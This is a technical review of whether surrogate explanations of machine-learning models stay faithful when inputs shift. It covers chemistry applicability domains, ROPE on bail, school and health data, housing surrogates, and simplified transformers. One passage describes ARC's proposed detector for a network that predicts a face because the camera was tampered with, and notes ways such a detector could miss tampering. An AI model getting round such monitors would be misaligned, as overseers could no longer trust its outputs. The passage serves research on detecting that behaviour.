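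With one descriptor, the boundary is where 1 + z² = 6, with z the number of standard deviations from the mean. The rule therefore rejects chemicals more than √5, or about 2.24, standard deviations from the mean. The size of the training set cancels out, so this limit is the same for 86 examples or 86,000. In the real data, six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceeded the cut-off.

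If the true relation is a straight line with the same random scatter σ everywhere, leverage also gives the expected rise in error. The standard deviation of the prediction error is then σ√(1 + h), which at the cut-off is only about 3% more than σ. The error can be greater if the line stops holding, as it did for the larger aldehydes, but leverage can't show this because its formula contains no outputs.

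### How predictions do on either side

How much error rises outside a domain depends on the model, the boundary and the chemical. Sahigara and colleagues studied two neural networks that estimate how strongly a chemical accumulates in living things. The original developers had randomly split 473 compounds into 378 for training and 95 for testing. One network's typical error was 0.591 in training and 0.600 in testing, and the other's rose from 0.581 to 0.634. These small rises are weak evidence of how the networks perform on unfamiliar chemicals, because a random split produces test compounds much like the training ones. Likewise, a surrogate's fidelity on applications held out at random is weak evidence of its fidelity on unfamiliar ones.

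Sahigara and colleagues therefore added 108 compounds from another source. For each way of drawing the boundary, they compared the error on the compounds outside it with the error on those inside. This is the right test of a domain rule. They note that predictions can even be better for the compounds outside, which would suggest that the boundary is in the wrong place.

A model can also fail on compounds that are well inside its domain. The OECD guidance gives the example of esters, which act on fish as narcotics. Adding a halogen atom elsewhere in a carbon chain usually doesn't change this mechanism, but adding one right next to the ester's carbonyl group lets the molecule react with large molecules in the body, and toxicity rises drastically. Such a compound may have ordinary values for every descriptor in the model.

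One remedy in the guidance is to apply four checks. A chemical must have physicochemical properties within the model's ranges, resemble chemicals that the model predicted correctly, contain the reactive groups that the model assumes, and pass a check on how the body might transform it. *GenoITS* uses a much looser rule and accepts a compound if any one of four methods does. Requiring chemicals to pass every check makes the remaining predictions more reliable but leaves fewer of them. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* sensibly judges each domain method by how much it improves performance and what share of chemicals it retains.

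According to the guidance, even a highly accurate model for narrow chemical classes has questionable value if those classes aren't on the regulator's list. A surrogate has the same problem if it is faithful only on applicants who never ask for an explanation.

### What carries over to surrogates

Checking each new case against a written domain, as chemists do, also suits surrogates well. An analyst can also compare errors inside and outside the domain, using disagreement between the surrogate and the black box in place of experimental error. This is much faster than the chemist's comparison, because the standard test of acute toxicity exposes fish to a chemical for 96 hours, whereas a computer model may answer thousands of queries a second.

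In *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021) fitted a neural network, mainly to gain speed, to the outputs of a program that predicts how long a processor will take to run a piece of code. The program handles 1,742 pieces a second, so it could label 100,000 training examples in about a minute. The network's average error against the program was 9.1%, and measuring this error doesn't require a real processor.

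Chemists use distance partly because experiments are scarce. An analyst who can run the black box has less reason to rely on it. If she wants to know whether the loan tree agrees with the black box for applicants with very high incomes, she should generate some and run both models on them. A distance rule is still useful to readers who can't run the black box, or to anyone who pays for each query. For them, the analyst should set the boundary using tests of agreement rather than distance alone.

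Closeness to the training inputs is especially weak evidence for a surrogate, because a short tree often disagrees with the black box on the very inputs used to fit it. The loan tree fails on most self-employed applicants even though it has seen plenty of them. The two-feature example shows the same thing in numbers. If both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r, the squared distance of a point from the centre, allowing for the correlation, is:

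D² = (x1² − 2r x1x2 + x2²) / (1 − r²)

With two descriptors, the leverage rule rejects a point when D² is above 8. At r = 0.99, the point (0.05, −0.05) has a D² of 0.5, so the rule accepts it. But the surrogate outputs "yes" there and the black box outputs "no".

At the same correlation, (1, −1) has a D² of 200 and is far outside the domain. A chemist would reasonably set aside a prediction for it, but for the analyst it is one of the most useful points to test. She can use a distance rule to find where the data provide no evidence, and she should then run the black box there.

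### Tests for shift in the inputs

Chemists usually judge one compound at a time. Many monitoring methods in machine learning instead use a two-sample test, which compares a batch of old inputs with a batch of new ones to assess whether both could have come from the same distribution.

In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) applied such a test to the artificial inputs that LIME creates. When LIME explains the classification of a text, it deletes words at random and runs the black box on what is left. For each of 717 newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity, they compared the shortened versions with the most similar posts in the training data. Their test, maximum mean discrepancy, searches a class of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between two samples. The test detects a shift if this difference is larger than chance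 would explain.

The test detected a shift for 417 of the posts with samples of two, and for all of them with samples of 20. It also detected a shift in the classifier's outputs for 239 posts with samples of two, and for every post with samples of 200. Results for an image classifier were similar. Detections rise with sample size partly because larger samples reveal smaller differences. Some shift is also to be expected, because removing words from a post makes it different from a complete one.

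More importantly, Rahnama and Boström describe fidelity as not much better than random. It fell as the shift grew in only some cases, so the shift may not be the main cause of the low fidelity. They recommend sampling real texts near the original instead of deleting words. This would help a reader predict the classifier's output on similar posts, but not determine whether a particular word mattered.

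A two-sample test on inputs, when used to monitor a surrogate, may flag a change that doesn't affect the surrogate's agreement with the black box, such as a new mix of employees whom the loan tree handles well. It may also miss a single unusual applicant in a batch of thousands, whom a leverage rule would probably catch.

### Changes in attributions

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, monitor the black box's attributions instead of its inputs to try to avoid irrelevant alarms. They compute attributions, usually with SHAP, for the new data and for held-out data from the training distribution, then train a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets. If it succeeds, the black box is using its features differently on the new data, and the classifier's weights indicate which features are responsible. They measure success by the AUC, the probability that the classifier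 ranks a random new case above a random held-out one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

One experiment used a model trained on artificial data with two independent features. The correlation between the features was gradually increased while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. Each detection method was rated by how closely its score followed this change, with 1 meaning a perfect linear match. The same test was run on real income data by increasing the share of people from a racial group absent from the training data.

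| What the method compares | Growing correlation | Growing share of a new group |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| The model's outputs (Wasserstein distance) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Each input feature separately (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The scores in the last column are for a boosted decision tree model. Attributions clearly beat the test on separate features when only the correlation changed, but comparing outputs did almost as well in both experiments and is simpler. The better argument for attributions is that they can locate a change. Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it to data from 2018. Among the places they tested, attributions changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth. Attributions also stayed the same when the researchers shifted a feature that did not affect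 the output, a shift that an input test would have detected.

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy. Neither limit matters much for fidelity. A more serious problem for surrogates is that the method ignores features the black box does not use, even if the surrogate uses them. In the two-feature example, the black box's attributions depend only on x2. If the features become independent but each keeps its own distribution, the attributions do not change and the detector misses the shift, while fidelity falls from 100% to 50%. Running both models on the new inputs and counting their disagreements would reveal the drop.

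Monitoring the surrogate's attributions instead would not help either. Mougan and colleagues varied the complexity of the monitored model and found that shifts had no visible effect on decision trees of depth one or two. The loan tree has a depth of two, so its attributions might look stable even while the loan model's attributions changed considerably.

### Outputs that arise for a different reason

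The halogenated ester was hard to detect because it had familiar properties but acted by a new mechanism. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, has proposed a way to detect when a neural network produces a familiar output by a new mechanism. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. The model may predict this because it has inferred either that a person is standing there or that someone will tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. The output is the same in both cases, so neither a fidelity score nor a test on outputs could distinguish them.

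ARC plans to find an explanation of the behaviour, then check whether each new instance happens "because of" that explanation and flag it if not. In a simplified version, researchers find a neuron that is active when a person is in front of the camera and leads the model to predict a face. If the model predicts a face while that neuron is inactive, something else must have caused the prediction. ARC does not expect to find such a neuron in practice, but argues that the same reasoning applies to more complicated representations.

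The plan requires access to the network's internals, and its explanations need not be readable. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, ARC considers explanations of up to the same size, so they would not be surrogates in the usual sense. ARC has no formal definition of an explanation yet, and thinks the main technical risk is failing to find explanations that are specific enough. Explanations can be larger than the system they explain. The rules of the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid of cells, fit into about 200 bits, but a regularity in the simulation might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC hopes that a search could find such patterns with no more computation than it takes to find and run the model, but says it has neither a strong argument for this in the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

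Even a working detector would miss some tampering. An explanation loose enough to cover both a real person and a tampered camera would never trigger a warning. If tampering were already common in the data used to find the explanation, the explanation would have to include it, and the detector would treat later cases as normal. The detector could also flag a new mechanism that is harmless.

A reliable check of whether an output arose "because of" the surrogate's rule would, however, catch a fault that distance rules and shift tests miss. In the two-feature example, the surrogate gives the right output at (−1, −1) for the wrong reason, and this check would reject the surrogate before any shift occurred.

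## Bail, school, health and housing data: surrogates tested on new populations

Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose two-feature example showed how little perfect fidelity can guarantee, also proposed ROPE ("robust post hoc explanations"), a method for fitting a surrogate that should stay faithful when the inputs change. They knew of no earlier attempt at this. In 2020 they tested ROPE on people from places whose data had not been used to fit the surrogate.

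### Three data sets, each divided by place

The bail data cover 31,000 defendants released by courts in two US states between 1990 and 2009, and record whether each committed a new crime while on bail. The school data cover 19,000 students in two districts, and record whether they graduated from high school on time. The health data cover 22,000 patients who visited hospitals in two California counties between 2010 and 2012, and record whether they had been diagnosed with diabetes.

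Each data set covered two states, districts or counties. Lakkaraju and colleagues picked one at random, fitted every surrogate to a black box's outputs there, and measured fidelity in the other. The main black box was a five-layer neural network, and they repeated the test with boosted trees, a random forest and a support vector machine.

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared ROPE with three existing methods, MUSE, LIME and SHAP. MUSE builds a global surrogate from two levels of rules. An outer rule picks out a group, such as defendants under 30, and inner rules give the output for people in that group. LIME and SHAP explain single outputs, so the researchers chose a few representative people and kept the local model for each. Everyone else's output comes from the nearest representative's local model.

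ROPE came in four versions. Two fit a single surrogate to everyone, either a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability) or a decision set (a collection of if–then rules). The other two divided people into clusters and fit a separate logistic regression or decision set to each. The number of clusters matched the number of representatives for LIME and SHAP and the number of outer rules for MUSE, which kept these explanations similar in size.

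### Fitting to the worst allowed shift

An ordinary surrogate minimises its average disagreement with the black box on the data at hand. ROPE aims to minimise disagreement under the worst shift in a set Δ, which the analyst chooses in advance:

choose g to minimise: max over δ in Δ of [average over x of loss(g(x + δ), f(x + δ))]

The loss measures how far apart the two outputs are. A shift δ lists one change for each feature, and the formula applies the same δ to everyone, for example by adding £1,000 to every income. Δ contains every δ in which no feature changes by more than δmax and the sizes of the changes add up to at most s0. Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted to limit how many features could change, because they expect readers to ask what happens when a few do. They limit the total size of the changes instead, as an approximation that makes the search manageable.

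Finding the worst shift for a whole population can still be intractable, so ROPE minimises a larger quantity, in which each input has its own worst δ:

max over δ of [average over x of loss] ≤ average over x of [max over δ of loss]

The right-hand side can't be smaller than the left, because it uses the worst δ for each input, which is at least as bad for that input as the δ that is worst for the whole population. A surrogate that does well on the right-hand side therefore also does well on the left.

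The right-hand side also has the form of adversarial training, a standard way to make neural networks resist small alterations to their inputs. Adversarial training repeatedly finds the most harmful alteration to a training input and adjusts the model to do better on the altered input. For logistic regression, ROPE approximates the loss near each input with a linear function of δ. Finding the worst δ is then a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

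In the two-feature example, suppose the data lie evenly along the diagonal from (−3, −3) to (3, 3), and Δ allows changes of up to 1 in total. The surrogate that tests x1 agrees with the black box, which tests x2, on all of the data. If everyone's x1 rises by 1, the surrogate switches to "yes" for inputs that started between −1 and 0, but the black box does not. They then disagree on a sixth of the data (17%), the most that any shift of the whole population can cause. When each input has its own δ, lowering x1 also produces disagreement for inputs between 0 and 1, and the figure rises to 33%. A surrogate that tests x2 never disagrees with the black box under either kind of shift, so ROPE would choose it, whereas ordinary fitting cannot distinguish the two surrogates.

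Letting each input move separately also protects against more kinds of shift. Adding the same δ to every input changes the averages of the features but not their variances or correlations. Separate moves can change all of these, so the quantity that ROPE minimises covers some shifts that its original objective ignores. But it covers only shifts in which every input's move stays within Δ. If x1 and x2 became fully independent, the surrogate that tests x1 would disagree with the black box half the time, more than the 33% above, because many inputs would have to move further than 1.

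For decision sets, ROPE can't use gradients, so it samples random shifts and searches for rules that hold up under all of them. It penalises a rule if the black box gives a different output at any sampled alteration of an input that the rule covers. To keep a mathematical guarantee for the search, Lakkaraju and colleagues check only whether the rule covers the original input, not the altered one. For example, a loan model might refuse exactly those applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, and a rule might describe it perfectly. An applicant at 41% falls under the rule. If a sampled shift takes her to 39%, the model approves her and the rule is penalised, even though the full set of rules would have approved her as well. The decision-set version therefore favours rules whose cases lie well away from the black box's boundary, and it can penalise a perfectly faithful rule whose cases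 lie close to it.

### Fidelity in the other state

These are the results for the bail data, with the neural network as the black box:

| Surrogate | Fidelity in the state used for fitting | Fidelity in the other state | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% | 64% | 19% |
| MUSE | 75% | 59% | 21% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 61% | 59% | 3% |
| ROPE, decision sets by cluster | 82% | 77% | 6% |

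The most secure finding is that the existing methods, LIME, SHAP and MUSE, lost 11% to 25% of their fidelity in the new places. This held in all 36 comparisons (three methods, three data sets and four black boxes). All four versions of ROPE lost less than 8% each time.

A small drop doesn't mean high fidelity. A coin toss agrees with a two-class model half the time in any state, so its expected drop is zero. On the school data, ROPE's single logistic regression had a fidelity of 57% in both districts, a drop of 0.00%, which was the best in the study. Always giving the black box's more common output might have done as well or better, but Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report how often each black box gives each output. With the neural network as the black box, the single logistic regression had a fidelity in the new places of 59% against LIME's 64% on the bail data, 68% against 69% on the health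 data, and 57% for both on the school data. It trailed LIME with the boosted trees and the random forest, but beat it on all three data sets with the support vector machine.

Any measure that rewards an explanation for not changing has the same weakness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a measure that gives a score of 1 to a method whose average explanation does not change under a mild shift, so a method that gave the same explanation for every input and every model would also score 1.

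The clustered decision sets are stronger evidence for ROPE because they had the highest fidelity in the new place on all three data sets. Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that robustness does not reduce fidelity on the original data, which is true of the clustered versions but not of the single ones. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the robust objective, because using several decision sets instead of one raised fidelity in the first state from 64% to 82%, and the study has no baseline that fits the same rules to the same clusters without allowing for shifts. Even the best surrogate disagreed with the network on 23% of defendants in the other state, which is too many to rely on it to explain an individual decision.

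Part of each drop may also come from ordinary overfitting rather than the change of state, because the higher figure in each row was measured on the records used to fit the surrogate. Overfitting would lower the figure for new defendants from the same state too. Its effect is probably minor, since the surrogates are fairly small and were fitted to thousands of records, but testing on a held-out sample from the first state would have shown how large it is.

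Another part may come from the mix of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted additive models and small trees to black boxes and compared fidelity across subgroups of a single population. It found gaps of up to 13.5%, and gaps remained even when the black box was trained on equal numbers of cases from each group. As with the self-employed in the loan example, such a gap lowers fidelity wherever the badly fitted group is more common. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not break down their results by subgroup, so a reader can't tell whether the surrogates failed on unfamiliar kinds of defendants or on a familiar kind that was more common in the other state.

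### How much the guarantee promises

ROPE's theory covers only the shifts in Δ. The difference between two states is not a small change to each defendant, and Lakkaraju and colleagues neither check whether the shift from the first state to the second is in Δ nor report the values of s0 and δmax they used. The results in the new places are therefore evidence that the method works somewhat beyond its theory, but they don't confirm the guarantee.

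The same applies to the proposition that ROPE preserves single-feature effects to within 2ε on average when its worst-case error over Δ averages at most ε.

In these experiments, though, ε can't be small. Because Δ includes "no change", ε is at least the rate at which the surrogate and the black box ordinarily disagree. For the single logistic regression on the bail data that rate is 39%, so the best possible bound on the error in an effect is 78%, with the two classes coded as 0 and 1. For the clustered decision sets the best possible bound is 36%. A surrogate that always predicted no effect would be wrong only when the black box's output flipped, which probably happens less than 36% of the time for a small change to one feature. The proposition is informative only if the surrogate already has high fidelity across all of Δ.

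ROPE is most useful to an analyst who has no inputs from the place where the bank or court will use the model next. If she has those inputs, she can run the black box on them and refit the surrogate.

### Artificial shifts and known rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues also generated artificial data so they could change one property at a time. Each data set had 5,000 points and between two and ten features. They trained a five-layer network on each set, fitted the surrogates, and then changed the correlations, means or variances of the features. They averaged the drop in fidelity over 100 runs.

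When the correlations changed, MUSE lost the most fidelity, closely followed by LIME and SHAP, while ROPE lost less than 10%. When the means changed, MUSE was fragile even under small shifts, but LIME and SHAP came closer to ROPE. Changes in the variances gave similar results. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP are more robust than MUSE because they fit their models to altered inputs as well as real ones.

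However, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained the artificial black boxes on randomly labeled points, so the networks could learn only noise, and surrogate results for them may not apply to networks that have learned real patterns. In the correlation test, the researchers drew one correlation between −1 and 1 and applied it to every pair of features. Ten features can't all have pairwise correlations below −1/9, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to draws below that limit.

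Another experiment tested whether the surrogates captured how the black box made its predictions. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a readable model on bail data from one state, treated it as a black box, and built surrogates for it using data from the other state. When the black box was a logistic regression, the distance between its weights and the surrogate's was 2.69 for ROPE's logistic regression, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. When the black box was a decision set, ROPE's single decision set recovered about 6.2 of the black box's rules on average, compared with 4.4 for MUSE.

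This is a stricter test than fidelity, because a surrogate can't pass by using a correlated feature. The results favour ROPE, but they are hard to interpret without the size of the original weights or the number of rules in the hidden model. The comparison also omits ordinary logistic regression, which could in principle recover another logistic regression almost exactly from its predicted probabilities.

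### Later work on explanations under shift

Some researchers have since tried changing the black box instead of the explanation. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023), Li, Qiao and colleagues trained image classifiers on wildlife photographs from three camera locations and tested them on a fourth. They measured the fidelity of attributions by revealing the most important pixels first and recording how quickly the classifier's confidence rose. The score fell from 0.778 on familiar locations to 0.584 on new ones.

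The proposed remedy is to train the classifier so that its attributions stay consistent when it sees blends of images from different places. This raised the score at new locations to 0.644 and the classifier's accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. A developer might well want both improvements, but an auditor can't use the method because it produces a different model from the one she has to explain.

Li and colleagues also tested explanations of a model that predicts how much land is urban. Their measure of explanation quality, which compares the model's attributions with those of models that experts have verified, fell from 0.535 to −0.113 in regions left out of the training. If the model uses the wrong features in a new region, an accurate explanation of it should get a low score, so the fall may reflect a fault in the model rather than in the explanation.

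Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied how explanations change when a company retrains its model on newer data. A customer who was told to raise her income may find that the new model gives more weight to her credit score. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the change in a network's parameters is at most about √(L × d / γ), plus a constant, where d is the size of the shift in the data, L measures how sensitive the old model is to its inputs, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Smaller parameter changes in turn limit the change in attributions.

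In experiments on life expectancy, loan and income data, standard training gave unstable explanations, while stronger weight decay and smoother networks made them more stable at similar accuracy. A bank could use these methods to give advice that stays valid longer, but it would still have to refit its surrogate after every retraining.

A surrogate can also be used to explain the shift itself. In *ShapShift*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) explain why a model's average output differs between two populations, for example why a bank's approval rate has risen. They fit a tree to the model's outputs on both populations together, then attribute the change in the average to changes in how many people take each branch. If the model's average output within a leaf differs between the populations, that part of the change counts as unexplained.

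One study compared a neural network's diabetes predictions for people at low and high risk according to family history. An ordinary ten-leaf surrogate tree left 73% of the difference in average predictions unexplained, even though it had data from both groups. Choosing splits that kept the model's average output in each leaf the same for both groups reduced this to 8.1%. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, with eight-leaf trees, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model tested.

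This success is limited to explaining the change in the approval rate. If the model approves half the applicants in a leaf in both populations, the leaf adds nothing to the unexplained part of the change, even though the tree can't distinguish the approved applicants from the refused ones. A tree like this can therefore account for a rise in the approval rate and still be useless to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her. It also needs data from both populations, so it can explain a shift only after the shift has happened.

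*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) also shows the value of new data in a small experiment. Its explainer imitates a network's internal activations rather than its outputs. As the researchers rotated and rescaled the inputs, the error of a fixed explainer grew steadily, while an explainer they adapted to the new inputs stayed almost as faithful as before.

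In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) try to prove a limit on what can be learned from test data. They consider a feature that is zero in all the test data. One model ignores it and another gives it a large weight. The two models produce identical outputs on those data, so every score computed from the outputs is the same, but their outputs differ once the feature is nonzero. The argument resembles the two-feature example and applies equally to a surrogate and its black box.

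Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify a model against such failures before deployment without access to its internals. This is too strong when an analyst can run the model on inputs of her choice, because she can switch the feature on and see whether the output changes. Their theorem assumes that she sees outputs only on sampled data. That is true of many audits, but black-box access can also include choosing the inputs. Querying does become hopeless if the model responds only to a rare combination of many features. Likewise, ROPE can probe a dormant feature that a single allowed change would activate, but not a combination that needs a larger change than Δ permits.

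### House prices at both ends of the income range

All of these studies test whether an explanation still matches the model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) also asked whether a faithful surrogate is as accurate as the model. He fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and defined a network's linearity score, λ(f), as the usual fidelity measure, R², of its best linear surrogate. A score near 1 means the network is almost linear. As a check, he trained a network on the curve y = x sin(x), which no straight line fits. The network had an R² of 0.98 against the true values, but its linearity score was −0.01.

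On medical insurance costs the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate copied the network closely. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear regression 0.78, and the surrogate 0.67. Eshbaugh takes this as a sign that the surrogate misses what makes the network better than a linear model. That is right, but some shortfall is inevitable, because least squares gives the linear regression the smallest squared error any linear model can have on the data used for fitting. A linear surrogate trained on something other than the true costs can at best equal it.

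To test the effect of distribution shift on housing data, Eshbaugh trained a network with one hidden layer on the middle 80% of California's income distribution, fitted a linear surrogate to the network, and tested both on the lowest and highest 10%. The errors below are root mean squared errors in predicted house prices, in units of $100,000 if he used the common version of the data.

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
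|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest tenth | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the highest tenth, the network's error was nearly 80% larger than in the middle group, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. The linearity score barely moved, so someone who monitored only fidelity would have missed the network's large loss of accuracy. Fidelity can still be a good measure of how well the surrogate describes the network, but a steady score isn't evidence that the network is still accurate.

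Eshbaugh describes the result for the lowest tenth as a collapse in fidelity and attributes it to highly nonlinear behaviour by the network. But the score is an R², so it also falls when the network's outputs vary less. The lowest tenth covers a narrow band of incomes, and income strongly predicts house prices, so the network's outputs there probably vary much less than in the middle group. If the mean squared difference between network and surrogate had stayed the same, halving the variance would have lowered the score from 0.65 to about 0.3, close to the reported 0.289.

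The published errors allow a rough estimate of the gap between the network and the surrogate. If the network's errors are unrelated to that gap, the surrogate's mean squared error equals the network's mean squared error plus the mean squared gap. The mean squared gap is then 0.718² − 0.519² = 0.246 for the middle group and 0.676² − 0.548² = 0.157 for the lowest tenth. On this estimate, the surrogate was closer to the network among the poorest tenth than in the middle group. The linearity scores then imply that the variance of the network's outputs fell from about 0.70 in the middle group to 0.22 in the poorest tenth, which would account for all of the apparent collapse.

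The assumption behind this estimate is reasonable for the middle group, which the network was trained on, but less so in the tails. It must be false for the highest tenth, where the surrogate's error is smaller than the network's. So the calculation shows that 0.289 is weak evidence of a collapse in fidelity among the poorest tenth, though it doesn't prove that fidelity held up there.

Measurements of droplet size in microfluidic devices show the same effect. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) tested a predictive model on 64 measurements from four published sources. The model's R² was 0.917 on all the measurements together, higher than on any source alone. On one source with six measurements, R² was −10.18, although the average error there, 8.5 micrometres, was smaller than the overall average of 12.2. The paper warns against interpreting R² alone for such small groups.

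The score could genuinely fall even if the network is linear in the lowest tenth, because the surrogate was fitted to the middle group and the network's slope may be different among poorer districts. Fitting a new linear surrogate to the lowest tenth would distinguish a change of slope from nonlinearity.

The study's evidence about distribution shift comes from only one data set, one simple network and two tails, and all its surrogates are linear. Its claim that fidelity and accuracy can diverge follows from their definitions, so it needs little evidence. The claim about low incomes needs more, starting with the mean squared difference and the variance for each income group.

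## Bracket matching and code completion: simplified transformers on new kinds of input

The surrogates for the bail and housing data were separate models fitted to a network's outputs. A researcher who can look inside a network can instead simplify some of its parts and use the simplified copy as the surrogate. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these copies often fail to match the original on new kinds of input, even though they keep most of its components and so might be expected to reach their outputs in the same way.

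### Attention, keys and queries

The networks in their experiments are transformers, the design behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, here single brackets or characters, and predicts the next one. Its attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. It combines the position's query with its own key and the key of every earlier position to get scores, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much information the position receives from each. If three positions score 5, 3 and 1, the usual conversion gives them about 87%, 12% and 2% of the attention.

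Researchers often interpret an attention head by working out what its keys and queries encode. Each key in Friedman and colleagues' bracket network has 32 numbers, too many to plot or read directly, so some simplification is hard to avoid.

### Balanced brackets

The first task used sentences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. It can do this by counting depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In `( [ ] { }` the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The depth ends at 1, and the last opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round.

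A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer learned something close to this method from 200,000 sentences. The first head spreads its attention widely, which lets the network estimate depth, and the second attends to the most recent open bracket at the right depth. Friedman and colleagues scored the network on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. It was always right on new sentences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, and almost always right on new patterns. On sentences with deeper nesting than in training, it was right about 75% of the time.

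They then simplified the second head in three ways. For projection, they collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences and kept only their components along the top few singular vectors, the directions that capture most of the variation. For clustering, they sorted the keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest group. The third method leaves the keys and queries unchanged but gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position, turning weights of 87%, 12% and 2% into 100%, 0% and 0%. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on a sample of data.

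A simplified transformer projected onto only four dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns it deviated considerably, although the original still handled them almost perfectly. Simplifying by clustering had the same weakness. Anyone who relied on the four-dimensional copy would have concluded that the original had learned a less general rule than it did.

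On short sentences with new patterns, the simplified head tended to attend to a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions. This suggests that the projection preserves the parity of the depth (whether it is odd or even) but blurs its exact value. Matching brackets always lie an odd number of positions apart, so parity is useful to the network and prominent in its keys and queries. The number of open brackets with the right parity grows with depth, from one at depth 2 to six at depth 12. An eight-dimensional copy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

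The comparison between familiar and new patterns is flawed because the familiar test sentences are much shorter than typical training sentences. They have at most 30 tokens, since long patterns rarely occur twice. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh sentences from the training distribution. Almost all had new patterns, and the results nearly matched those for long sentences with new patterns. An ordinary held-out sample would therefore have exposed the weakness of the four-dimensional copy. This part of the experiment is better evidence that an easy test set overstates fidelity than that distribution shift reduces it. Deeper nesting is a real shift, since no training sentence went beyond depth 10.

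The copy that attends to only one position matched the original on every test except greater depth, where it was slightly more accurate. On deep sentences, the original's highest score often goes to the right bracket, but too much of the attention goes elsewhere. For example, if the right bracket scores 5 and ten others score 3 each, the right one receives only 42% of the attention. Giving the right bracket all the attention corrects the mistake. This makes the copy more accurate but a worse explanation, because it hides a fault in the network, as the surrogate in the two-feature example did.

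### Java and other programming languages

Friedman and colleagues next trained four-layer networks, with four heads per layer, to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They tested the networks on new Java functions, on Java functions with deeper nesting, and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The first set is an ordinary held-out sample, so this is a fairer test of distribution shift. They applied projection to one head at a time. Among the characters that the original network predicted correctly, they counted how often the simplified network made the same prediction.

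Agreement was higher on Java than on the other languages, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification, though only three networks were trained. The difference was small for spaces and Java keywords, which a network can often predict from the few characters before them, and larger for closing brackets and words that had already appeared in the function.

For one head that stood out, cutting the keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 left agreement on repeated words at 75% in Java and as low as 61% in unseen languages. It seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the network copy what followed it. For instance, if a function has already used the name `totalPrice`, such a head can help complete `totalP`.

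Because the count includes only characters that the original predicted correctly, every disagreement in it is an error by the simplified network. The count leaves out cases where the simplified network is right and the original is wrong. A separate breakdown for closing brackets found lower agreement where the original was wrong, which makes the simplified network less useful for explaining the original's mistakes.

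Deeper nesting in Java produced no discernible gap overall. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the network can also use the surrounding text to predict the next bracket, so it depends less on exact depth. For closing brackets alone, however, agreement was lower at greater depth. These results can both be true because closing brackets are a small share of all characters, so a drop in agreement on them can leave the overall average almost unchanged.

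They also tried SCAN, a set of artificial instructions such as "turn thrice" that a network must translate into commands. They found no gap when a verb that had occurred only as an isolated word in training appeared in familiar constructions, and a small one when sequences were longer than in training. Earlier work had found that networks that generalise well represent the new verb much like the other verbs, so directions found from the training data would work for it too. The size of a gap therefore probably depends more on whether an input needs the directions that the simplification discarded than on how unusual the input looks to a person.

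### Strong and weak features

Friedman and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gaps. One is that the projection was fitted to too narrow a range of inputs, so it leaves out directions that only unfamiliar inputs use. In that case, refitting it on a wider range should help. The other is that the network represents some features only weakly. These features account for little of the variation in the keys and queries, so the projection drops them, which has little effect until an input depends on them.

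Suppose keys vary along two directions, taking values of 3 or −3 on the first and 0.5 or −0.5 on the second. The variances are 9 and 0.25, so the first direction accounts for 97% of the variation and a projection onto it alone looks excellent. The projection works as long as no other position shares the right position's value on the first direction. If another does, only the discarded direction can separate them.

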